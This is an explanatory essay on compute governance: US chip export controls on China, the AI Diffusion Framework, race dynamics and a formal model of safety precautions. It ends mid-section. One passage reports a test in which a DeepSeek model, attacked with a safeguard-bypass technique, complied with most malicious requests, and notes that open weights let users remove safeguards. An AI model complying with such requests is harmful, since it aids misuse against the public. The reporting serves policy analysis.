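# Can compute governance serve AI safety when states control chips for other reasons?

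## What controlling compute means, and three reasons states do it

Compute governance is the use of control over "compute" (computing power and the chips that supply it) to influence who develops artificial intelligence (AI) and under what conditions. Governments practise it when they refuse to license chip exports, pay for a national supercomputer, or require companies to report very large computing jobs. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, regard it as the most practical way to limit the worst risks, because advanced chips are physical objects that very few companies can make. The governments that control compute use that control mostly for other purposes, such as gaining military advantage and supporting domestic industry.

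### Chips, clusters and the companies behind them

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a huge number of simple arithmetic operations at once. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which was first designed for drawing images. AI researchers began using GPUs around 2010 to 2012. To train a model, a developer runs large amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers, or weights, a little at a time. The number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. Running the finished model for users is called inference. A single answer takes far less compute than training, but models have so many users that inference accounts for most AI computing.

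Training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest level of capability at the time, takes thousands of chips linked in a cluster. NIPP (2024), a US institute for security policy, put the biggest training runs of late 2024 at 10,000 to 50,000 GPUs working for several months, in facilities that held 100,000 or more. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws more than 25 megawatts at 10.2 kilowatts for each eight-chip machine, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The paper also reports that the compute used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over thirteen years, doubling about every six months. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips.

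Those chips pass through only a few companies. Nvidia, an American firm, designed over 90% of data-centre GPUs, according to estimates available in early 2024. Other designers of AI chips include AMD and Google. Nvidia does not manufacture its own chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced chips, and in 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for the finest manufacturing processes, with Samsung holding the rest. TSMC relies on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google buy chips in bulk and rent them out over the internet, and most AI developers rent from these companies or have partnerships with them.

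New companies cannot easily enter this chain, because ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop and a new chip factory takes years to build. A government with authority over one of the existing companies can therefore affect buyers worldwide. The United States has authority over Nvidia and the three cloud companies, and considerable influence over the Dutch and Taiwanese governments.

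### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

Data, algorithms and skilled people also go into an AI model, and a government could try to regulate any of them. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the most promising target because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply is concentrated, as just described.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. One can cover several football fields, needs permits and a major power connection, and costs up to several billion dollars. Sastry and colleagues caution that an owner could put chips underground or inside another industrial site. They also note that an observer can't tell from a satellite image what the computers inside a building are doing, and most large data centres do ordinary computing.

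A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. AI chips are excludable because whoever has one can deny others access, most crudely by unplugging it. Two users also cannot use the same capacity at the same time. An algorithm is harder to restrict, since anyone who has read the paper describing it can use it and pass it on. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

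Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast each one works. The 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second and models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A cluster at the first threshold would need about twelve days to reach the second, and somewhat longer in practice because real clusters never run at full speed.

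Most industries face rules on the sale and use of their products. Sastry and colleagues expect rules on use to remain necessary for AI, but for the gravest risks they also want some control over training, which needs a building full of hardware. They argue that a trained model is a file that a thief can copy or a company can publish, and each copy then runs on comparatively few chips that nobody can track.

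They describe three things an authority could do with that control. The first is visibility, or finding out who is building what. Most developers rent their chips, so a regulator can't learn who is training a model in a data centre just from knowing where it is. The cloud company knows because it bills by the chip-hour. Governments could require it to verify the identity of large customers and report their biggest jobs, much as banks must report large cash payments. It could do this without reading customers' data. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, note that inference clusters exchange constant internet traffic with users, while training clusters typically read data stored on site, so even coarse records help to tell the two apart.

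Allocation means deciding who gets compute and how much. Sastry and colleagues sketch a "compute reserve", run by one or more governments, that would buy most or all of the newest chips at market price and release them at a chosen rate. In their example, the reserve reviews the evidence on safety every six months. If progress has moved faster than precautions, it fills half of each order and holds the other half until the next review, perhaps using the held chips for work unrelated to AI. Manufacturers would keep their income and their reason to build factories. But chips would cost more, the stock would lose value in storage, and officials would control the pace of a whole technical field, a power societies rarely grant to anyone. An export control, a rule that forbids selling listed goods abroad without a government licence, is also a form of allocation. It withholds chips from buyers in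 particular countries but does not limit how fast other developers grow.

The third use, enforcement, means preventing or punishing breaches of a rule. One proposal is to design chips that exchange data at full speed with a small, pre-approved group of other chips and only very slowly with any others. A buyer could run many modest jobs on these chips but could not efficiently join thousands of them for one frontier training run. Heim and colleagues noted in 2024 that no such chips existed, and Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through hardware highly speculative.

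The paper warns that compute governance is "a double-edged sword" because the same powers can be used to infringe civil liberties, protect those already in power and entrench authoritarian regimes. A register of every advanced chip and its owner would help a safety regulator find the few organisations able to train a dangerous model, but it would also help a repressive government find the data centre that hosts its critics. Reports to a regulator would also be valuable to spies. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues disclose that several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, a leading AI developer, and say it is healthy for readers to suspect bias.

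### One shipment, three motives

Sastry and colleagues write about what "policymakers" could do, using the word for authorities that are, ideally, legitimate. Which of the possible uses these authorities take up depends on their motives, and three recur. The safety motive is to prevent AI catastrophes, above all human extinction or loss of control over AI systems, whoever builds them. The security motive is to gain or keep a military and intelligence advantage over a rival state. The trade motive covers revenue, markets, domestic industry and concessions in trade talks.

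Suppose a chip designer asks its government for a licence to sell 20,000 advanced chips to a company in a rival state. In 2024, that many chips were enough for a frontier training run.

A government with a trade motive should usually approve a chip sale. The designer earns money to put into its next product, and the buyer keeps writing software for the designer's chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made a version of this argument to President Trump, according to the magazine Phenomenal World (2025). He said America is better off if China depends on US-designed chips than if it has none of them. A refusal also sends the order to a competitor. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the critics' argument that blocked sales send revenue to Chinese chip companies and so help them reach a competitive scale. The study finds this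 reasoning sound, but only as an objection to banning chip sales without any other controls. The US controls of October 2022 also restricted the equipment that Chinese firms would need to make their own chips. A government with a trade motive may still withhold a licence during a negotiation until the rival gives something in return.

A government motivated by security refuses to export the chips because twenty thousand of them could train models for weapons design, intelligence work or cyberattacks, and would narrow the gap between the two countries. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a strategy that combines refusal with building more compute at home. The goal is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, before China does, in the belief that the winner will dominate for a century. Wired-Gov's expert comment *AI export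 controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) describes the purpose of US policy similarly, as slowing Chinese AI and giving the United States more time to advance its own. It also expresses doubt that hardware controls alone can stop China from developing advanced AI.

The question is harder to answer when the motive is safety, because there are arguments both for and against refusing to supply chips. The case for refusing is that if fewer organisations can train frontier models, fewer can make a disastrous mistake, and it is easier to get them to agree on limits. A country with a comfortable lead can also delay a model that looks dangerous without falling behind, whereas a rival that has already drawn level has less reason to accept a joint slowdown. The case against is that a refusal may persuade the rival that it is in a race, and developers in a race tend to cut safety work.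 People who share the safety motive disagree about which course is better. In a forum post on the partial lifting of US controls, alesziegler asked whether the change was good or bad for humanity and found the usual arguments that it was very bad unconvincing.

The effect of blocking a chip sale depends largely on where the chips go instead. Sastry and colleagues report that in early 2024 even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders. In a market that tight, the seller quickly finds another buyer, quite possibly a frontier developer in its own country. A state acting for security reasons would count that as a second gain. But it may not improve safety, because the same 20,000 chips now train a frontier model somewhere else, and whether the world is any safer depends on how careful the new owner is.

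A government motivated by safety also has options between approving and refusing a sale. It could approve the sale of chips with the networking limit described above, or it could keep the chips at home and rent out access to them. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* suggests selling no chips to China but giving Chinese companies broad access to cloud computing, with monitoring for dangerous workloads. The essay concedes that China might find this offer condescending. An official who wants to keep Chinese AI behind would object because the customer would still get most of what it wanted to buy.

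### The worry about borrowed controls

In a short forum post, Heramb Podar called the Biden administration's chip controls a step in the right direction, and they made him more confident that controlling compute could have a real effect. But he thought US policymakers wanted to curb China's technological growth and gain ground in a trade war, not to pause AI. He expected this difference to divide policymakers from people who work on AI safety. He also thought the controls made China more likely to treat AI as a race, a danger he felt received too little discussion.

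*Export Controls Are AI Safety* offers a reply, though to a different writer, Zilan Qian, who had argued against describing export controls as AI safety. The essay accepts that safety researchers, opponents of China and protectionists support the controls for different reasons. It argues that officials' motives don't change the result, because fewer chips in fewer hands means less proliferation of dangerous AI, as with nuclear weapons. It also holds that the United States can restrict chips and still discuss safety with China, because different institutions handle each. The essay does fault American researchers for expecting Chinese colleagues to welcome the controls, since people can agree that few should hold powerful AI and still disagree about who those few should be.

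The essay is right that a policy can reduce a risk its makers never considered. But the nuclear comparison concerns how many parties hold a technology, while Podar's concern was partly about speed. If the main danger is that the leading companies will build systems they cannot control, keeping chips from their competitors does not directly reduce it. It might help by giving the leaders time to be careful, but it might equally help them build such systems sooner if they end up with the chips and the money.

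### What "tractable" can mean

Advocates often call compute governance tractable, meaning that governments can actually do it. The word runs together three claims that need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that a government can adopt the control, and governments have already adopted several. By 2024 the United States had restricted chip exports and ordered companies to report large training runs, and it and the European Union had each put about $50 billion into subsidies for chipmaking. None of these measures required the leading developers to slow down. Sastry and colleagues expect much more resistance to a direct cap on chip production, which would probably cut chipmakers' profits and bring lasting opposition from powerful firms. They also see reason to doubt that rival blocs would agree on a common pace.

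A government may adopt a rule and then fail to enforce it. Chips are easier to trace than software, but a buyer can still smuggle them or rent them in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, enforces US export controls. Sastry and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that there were serious doubts about how well the controls on China were working.

The third claim, that a control makes a catastrophe less likely once it is adopted and enforced, is the one that matters for safety. Compute is an imperfect proxy for danger. As algorithms become more efficient, developers need less compute to reach a given capability, so a fixed limit restrains less every year. Some capable systems also take relatively little compute to train. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human and took fewer than 10^23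 operations to train, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 needed. A dangerous biological model of that size would fall below any limit set for frontier models, and a limit low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models. They defend compute controls on the grounds that the most capable models at any given time will still come from the few developers with the most chips, as long as adding compute keeps improving capability. This helps more if the danger lies in being first to a new capability than if it begins at a fixed level of capability that more and more people can afford to reach.

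A policy's success on one count is weak evidence that it will succeed on the others. A ban on sales to a single rival may pass easily and be enforced reasonably well without affecting the most advanced developers. A worldwide cap on training might do far more to prevent catastrophe, but only if governments that distrust one another agreed to it and could check that the others complied.

For any particular control, then, it is worth asking four things:

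1. Whom does it restrain? A limit on foreign buyers and a limit on the leading domestic companies address different dangers, even if both apply to the same chip.
2. What does the state want from it? Officials often give several reasons at once, so their later decisions are better evidence than the announcement.
3. What would safety require in the same situation? In the case of the 20,000 chips, it would require some assurance about whoever ends up using them, at home as well as abroad.
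4. What happened when the state's aim and the needs of safety differed? While security and safety both favour refusing a sale, nobody can tell from the refusal which of them the government is acting on. That becomes visible when a refusal starts to cost the exporter money, or when the same caution would mean slowing down a company at home.

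## The US chip controls on China since October 2022

Rules that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 required a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to any buyer in China, and officials reviewed applications with a presumption of denial. An American chip designer that applied in 2023 to sell 20,000 of its best AI chips to a Chinese company would almost certainly have been refused. Earlier controls had named particular organisations, such as the telecoms company Huawei, or covered only military uses. BIS abandoned this approach for advanced chips because China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which companies and the armed forces share technology, meant that exporters could seldom tell where a chip would end up.

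### Chips, factories and goods made abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence for a chip only if it reached two thresholds, one for calculating speed and one for the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. The speed score is the number of trillions of operations a chip can carry out each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The threshold was 4,800, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The data rate threshold was 600 gigabytes per second. Data rate matters because the chips in a training cluster constantly pass results to one another. Nvidia's A100, then a standard training chip, reached both thresholds, with a speed score of 4,992 and a data rate of exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

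A ban on chips alone would have let Chinese factories make substitutes with American machines, so the Bureau of Industry and Security also required licences for equipment bound for advanced chip factories in China. The bureau's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) defines these as factories that make processors of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or later, working memory of 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory with 128 layers or more. Officials denied licences by default for Chinese-owned factories and decided case by case for those owned by multinationals.

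The rule also applied to people. An American engineer now needed a licence to service a machine in such a factory, even if US export law did not otherwise cover the machine. Within a week, *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China* (poppinfresh, 2022) relayed reports that Americans in China's chip industry had stopped work for fear of breaking the law.

Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan and never pass through the United States, so an ordinary export rule would not cover them. BIS used the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to some goods made abroad. The rule covers a chip above the limits if the seller knows it is going to China and the chip is either the direct product of listed American technology or software, or made in a factory whose essential equipment is such a product. Advanced chipmakers everywhere depend on American design software and machines,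 so in practice the rule covers nearly all of them. BIS applied another version to 28 Chinese organisations, including several national supercomputing centres, because many supercomputer parts are made abroad with American technology.

### Repairs in 2023 and 2024

Nvidia soon designed around the chip limits. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), Nvidia cut the data rate of the A100 and the newer H100 from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and offered the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. They did AI calculations about as fast as the originals but needed no licence, because the rule covered only chips that reached both the processing and data-rate limits.

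The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed this gap in October 2023. According to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, it dropped the limit on data rate and kept the limit on calculating speed. It also limited "performance density", roughly speed relative to chip area, to stop designers from evading the controls by splitting a large chip into several small ones. Exporters had to notify the government about chips just below the limits, and the government had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Companies headquartered in China now needed a licence wherever they took delivery, so they could not avoid the controls by buying through foreign subsidiaries.

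The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended how quickly it had imposed the 2022 controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Industry had asked for longer notice, but BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stock up on chipmaking equipment and supercomputer parts. The flaw in the chip limits also gave Chinese companies time to stock up, since they could legally buy A800s and, from the spring of 2023, H800s until BIS changed the rule.

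The next large revision, in December 2024, focused on China's ability to make its own chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) lists new controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and three types of software, and the addition of 140 organisations to the Entity List, the register of foreign parties that need special licences. BIS also restricted high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Two new foreign direct product rules extended US authority to listed machines made abroad, which could be covered if they contained even one American chip. By then Nvidia had designed another chip, the H20, to stay within the limits, and its sale to China became a separate dispute in 2025.

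### The reasons officials gave

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced the new thinking three weeks before the first rule, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Special Competitive Studies Project* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States used to be content with staying a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in key technologies, but that for technologies such as advanced chips "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He also praised the restrictions on Russia as proof that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time.

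In the 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security described its aim as "restricting the PRC's access to advanced computing for its military modernization". It cited the use of computing in nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and intelligence work, and raised the surveillance of Chinese citizens as a human rights concern. Neither Sullivan's speech nor the rule's stated reasons mention AI accidents or the loss of human control over AI. The bureau came closest in December 2024, when it warned that advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Safety researchers share that worry, but it concerns how people might misuse a working system.

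The measures fit these aims, since they restrained Chinese buyers and left American developers free to train any model. In the same speech, Sullivan promoted $52 billion for American chipmaking and research, and a possible national facility to give any American researcher access to advanced computing. A government worried about the technology itself would have had reason to add some limit or test at home.

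Ideas from AI safety may still have influenced the policy. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, traces the controls partly to compute governance. It says researchers first developed this approach to prevent anyone from misusing AI, and that the focus then narrowed to China. It also notes that Open Philanthropy, a foundation strongly interested in AI risk, was a major funder of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and that several people from the centre went on to shape the controls in government. That would make safety researchers one source of the method, but it doesn't show that officials adopted their purpose. Commenting on poppinfresh's post, Charles He thought it very unlikely that fear of world-changing AI had motivated the policy even in part, and pointed out that nearly everyone believes AI is important in some sense.

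### Fewer chips, but a small gap between models

The controls reduced equipment sales. The Congressional Research Service reports that direct US exports of chipmaking equipment to China fell 38%, from $6.8 billion in 2021 to $4.2 billion in 2024, though the 2024 figure was still three times that of 2014. These figures exclude goods that American firms sold through other countries. BIS had also left some important Chinese companies off its lists, including a leading memory maker, which could keep buying American machines.

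The newest estimates of Chinese chip output come from *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, the American developer of Claude. It cites an analysis of company plans which projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage could fall even if Huawei's output grows, as long as Nvidia's grows faster. Another study cited in the paper estimates that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if it tightened its controls further.

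Chinese models lag by much less than these ratios suggest. Anthropic puts the best American systems "at least several months ahead" but calls such estimates uncertain. The company competes with Chinese developers and wants stricter controls, so it has an interest in showing that the controls work and that they still have loopholes. It attributes the small American lead to the talent of Chinese researchers, their access to American chips through loopholes, and distillation (training one model on the answers of another).

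A large advantage in chips gives only a modest lead in time, partly because training methods keep improving. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. A rival with the same methods but one eleventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's model once methods became eleven times more efficient, which would take about 21 months at that rate. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, it would take 16 months. The delay could be shorter still, because a rival can concentrate its chips on one training run while the leader uses most of its own to serve customers.

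Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful", but CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* finds limited progress towards their original goals and a "clearly accelerated" Chinese drive for self-reliance. The two assessments conflict less than they seem to, because China can put far more effort into making chips and still make few good ones. It is hard to tell how much of that effort the controls caused. In 2014, eight years before BIS restricted advanced chips across the whole country, China had already adopted a national policy to lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030.

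### What DeepSeek did and did not show

In December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's final training run at about $6 million. Many commentators concluded that the controls had failed, or that clever engineering had made chips unimportant.

Amodei disputed the comparison behind the second conclusion. In his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he wrote that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek had not done for millions what cost others billions. He told ChinaTalk that V3 contained real innovations but followed the existing trend of falling costs. The difference this time was that a Chinese company had taken the next step in that trend.

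Amodei relied on estimates of DeepSeek's chip stock by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, and stressed that DeepSeek had not confirmed them. By these estimates, the company had about 50,000 chips, including around 10,000 H100s, which must have come through smugglers or other countries. The rest included H800s, which it could have bought legally before October 2023, and H20s, which were still legal in early 2025. The Congressional Research Service also reports that DeepSeek used the H800, so its success is good evidence that the 2022 limits were badly drawn. Amodei said his company had noticed early on that developers could train around a slower connection between chips.

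It is much weaker evidence about the limits that replaced them, because DeepSeek already owned chips from before the change. It also did not show what a Chinese developer could do without a large stock of American hardware. Amodei argued that controls had little chance of keeping a determined company from getting tens of thousands of chips, but a better chance of keeping it from getting a million, which would cost tens of billions of dollars. He expected AI that surpasses almost all people at almost everything to need millions of chips. A rival might steal such a model, but would still need many chips to run it widely.

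DeepSeek's models also gave safety researchers a reason to care who has the chips. Anthropic's paper reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version of R1 using a common technique for getting around safeguards, and the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, so anyone who downloads them can remove the remaining safeguards. These findings support keeping chips from a careless developer, whether it is Chinese or American.

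### The argument that a lead leaves room for caution

In 2017 Amodei warned about an AI race between the United States and China, and by 2025 he was among the best-known supporters of the chip controls. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, asked him how he had moved from one position to the other.

Amodei answered that the race is most dangerous when it is close. If two rivals are level, each has strong economic and military reasons to keep going, and neither can risk stopping to check its work. Opponents of American safety laws had argued that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down, and he called that argument "absolutely correct". A country could escape this problem by getting further ahead. Building faster would use up the time it wanted for caution, but holding its rival back would not. He suggested that with a two-year lead, the United States might spend six months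 making its systems safe and still be first. He granted that this approach "may be futile".

The argument depends on whether companies in the leading country would use the lead for caution. Amodei said that American companies can coordinate because one law can bind them all, whereas no authority has power over both the United States and China. The six months of caution would have to come from such a law or from restraint shared by every leading company, and the export controls provide neither. Until the 2026 proposals to slow frontier AI, it was an open question whether American developers would use a lead this way.

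Anthropic repeated the case in 2026 with larger numbers, arguing that the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. It added that safety talks with China would go best from such a position. The company also wants democracies to adopt AI faster and says models will increasingly help to build their successors. Faster adoption and AI-assisted development would both tend to shorten the time a lead leaves for caution.

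### The argument that controls start the race

Critics say the controls create the race that an American lead is supposed to make safe. In the discussion under poppinfresh's post, Geoffrey Miller wrote that China would conclude from the rule that the United States considers AI central to future power and sees itself in an arms race. He could think of few better ways to get China to invest more. Many of the students he had taught online at a Chinese university already treated learning about AI as a patriotic duty. Another commenter, aogara, expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years but thought they also raised the chance of war. He also regretted the loss of American influence, since China has less reason to accept American safety standards if it no longer buys American chips.

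The Cairo Review argues that officials in Washington have come to believe the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive and lasting advantage. Once Beijing believes this too, neither country can let the other build it first, and each may consider attacking the other's data centres. China might move against Taiwan if it thought chips made there were about to let American companies build AGI first. The controls also push Chinese firms to build their own supply chain and make it harder to agree on safety rules, which cannot work worldwide without China.

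The danger of pre-emptive attack is the most serious part of the case, because it requires only a belief that the other side is about to win, whether or not the controls work. The claim about cooperation is weaker, and the essay itself contains evidence against the strongest form of that claim. China presented a new network of AI safety institutes in Paris in February 2025, and Chinese researchers joined Western ones at a safety meeting in Singapore soon afterwards, both more than two years after the first rule. Amodei had heard that American officials who tried to discuss AI safety with China met little interest. These examples cannot settle the point for either side, because nobody can observe the talks that would have taken place without the controls.

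On the forum, aogara had also written that China more or less did not care about existential risks from AI. Another commenter, ofer, asked for evidence and pointed to principles the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published in 2019, which called for research on the risks of superintelligence and for avoiding a "malicious AI race". aogara replied that two leading Western developers, OpenAI and DeepMind, had explicitly committed to preventing catastrophe, and that he knew of no comparable group in China. He conceded that the Chinese state would probably be better at enforcing limits if it decided to have them.

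### A mathematical model of the race

Both arguments concern how much caution a developer can take without falling behind. *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this trade-off as a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and then chooses a level of precaution, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

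Teams also differ from the public in caring who wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team values a rival's safe victory as much as its own, to 1, where it considers that victory no better than a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' capabilities and the leader is ahead of its nearest rival by Δ. The leader wants to be careful, but if it takes too many precautions, the rival can overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader's level of precautions is s, the rival must cut its own to just below s − Δ, which is also its chance of a safe victory. If the rival stays behind, it can expect (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. Overtaking is better for the rival only when s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ/e. The leader can therefore take precautions up to Δ/e, which leaves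 a 1 − Δ/e chance of disaster. If the gap is larger than the enmity, the leader can take full precautions (s = 1).

Export controls may widen the gap by holding back the rival, and they may also raise enmity by persuading each side that the other means it harm. The invented numbers below illustrate how the two effects combine.

| Situation | Gap (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's precautions | Chance of disaster |
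|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before controls | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Wider gap, same enmity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Wider gap, enmity up by half | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 60% |
| Wider gap, enmity up by 80% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |

Controls reduce the danger when they widen the gap proportionally more than they raise enmity. Amodei describes the case in the second row of the table, and the critics describe the case in the fourth.

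Two other results from the model bear on chip controls. The first is that more teams generally mean more danger, because the leader's nearest rival is then likely to be closer. If capabilities are spread evenly, the average gap between the top two is a third of the whole range with two teams and a sixth with five. The second is that knowledge of capabilities raises the danger, because a leader that can see a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay in front. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities anywhere between 0 and 0.6, they take precautions of 0.3 when neither knows how capable anyone is, but the winner's precautions average 0.2 when both know everything. The second result suggests a drawback of compute governance, which is attractive partly because it reveals who can build what. The model leaves out the possibility that such knowledge could help governments enforce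 an agreement.

### Which facts would decide between the two

Under the model, Sullivan's goal of "as large of a lead as possible" seems odd as a way to improve safety. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader can take full precautions. Widening the gap further makes nobody safer, and can do harm if it causes more hostility. A government that wanted a lead for the sake of caution would aim for one that was long enough and then try to calm the rival. Sullivan's phrase reasonably describes the aim of a government that wants military superiority, since that aim has no such stopping point.

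Whether the controls give the leading AI developer more time depends on who its nearest rival is. Amodei counted three to five American companies able to build models at or near the frontier, and one in China. If the leader's closest competitor is another American company, holding back DeepSeek gives the leader no extra time. In that case, the controls help only if a law or agreement makes the American companies slow down together, so that their lead over China determines how much time they have. Without one, the controls could widen the national lead by a year, and the leading developer may still be only weeks ahead of its closest competitor.

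Whether the lead lasts long enough depends partly on when dangerous AI arrives. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up in chipmaking over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period to fall between 2026 and 2030. If he is right, the controls widen the gap when it matters, and China's self-reliance comes too late to close it. If the danger comes in the late 2030s, the United States may have given up its influence over Chinese computing for a lead that has since disappeared. On the forum, aogara similarly concluded that people who expect AI to develop slowly should value keeping that influence more.

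The effect on enmity is the hardest to measure. It would help to know whether Chinese developers shortened their safety tests after October 2022, or whether Beijing dropped plans for cooperation, citing the controls. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, but without a comparable count from before the controls, that figure is not evidence of their effect. The effect also depends on the starting level, because enmity in the model cannot exceed 1. If it was already 0.8, it could rise by at most a quarter, and any control that widened the gap by more than a quarter would reduce the danger. If the two countries were on fairly good terms over AI in 2022, enmity had much more room to rise. Washington had by then spent several years restricting Huawei and other Chinese firms, which suggests that relations were already poor,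 but Chinese researchers may still not have regarded an American success as a disaster.

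## The AI Diffusion Framework and its repeal

On 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licence requirement for exports of advanced AI chips to every country. The requirement had previously covered only China and some other countries. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also restricted the export of AI models. *Trump administration charts new path on AI export controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, describes this as the first export control on model weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule.

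### Three groups of countries

The Framework's favoured group consisted of the United States and 18 allies: Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Companies based there could buy chips without a licence if they certified that they would not pass the chips to outsiders, or rent outsiders enough of them to train a frontier model. BIS chose countries whose governments guarded against diversion (the illegal resale of chips to forbidden buyers) and whose companies were likely to use AI to advance interests shared with the United States.

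BIS kept the existing presumption of denial for China and other countries under US arms embargoes. All remaining countries fell into a middle group, which included India, Switzerland, the Gulf states and EU members such as Poland and Portugal. Buyers there could import chips up to certain limits, and many more if they accepted strict security conditions.

### How many chips a middle-group country could import

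BIS set the limits in computing power, measured by adding up the speed scores of all the chips in a shipment. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. Each middle-group country could license chips with a combined score of 790 million between 2025 and 2027, enough for about 50,000 H100s or 22,000 of the newer B200s, which score about 36,000 each.

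There were other ways in, each with its own limit:

| Route into a middle-group country | Combined score | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, whole country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government gave security assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
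| One approved company, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

The United Arab Emirates was in the middle group. If its government had given the assurances, ordinary buyers could have imported 100,000 H100s by the end of 2027. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also approved G42, the country's leading AI company, G42 could have installed another 320,000. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explains that an approved company's chips do not count towards the country's total. An American cloud company with worldwide approval could put up to 7% of its computing power in any one middle-group country, so a company with a million H100s could have added 70,000. The total would have been 490,000 chips, almost ten times the basic allowance.

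The limits were therefore tight mainly for buyers who could not or would not meet the security conditions. But American officials had discretion over approvals, and they could approve a company from the middle group only if its government had an arrangement with the United States.

BIS set the company limits about twelve months behind the cluster size it expected the most advanced models to need. It wanted middle-group countries to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", but the limits alone would not have guaranteed that they stopped there. If a country put all 50,000 of its H100s in one cluster and ran them at 40% of their top speed, it could complete 10^26 operations in about two months. BIS considered models trained with that much computation dangerous enough to control. It relied on the conditions attached to approval to keep approved companies from training them in middle-group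 countries.

### Security conditions and the control on weights

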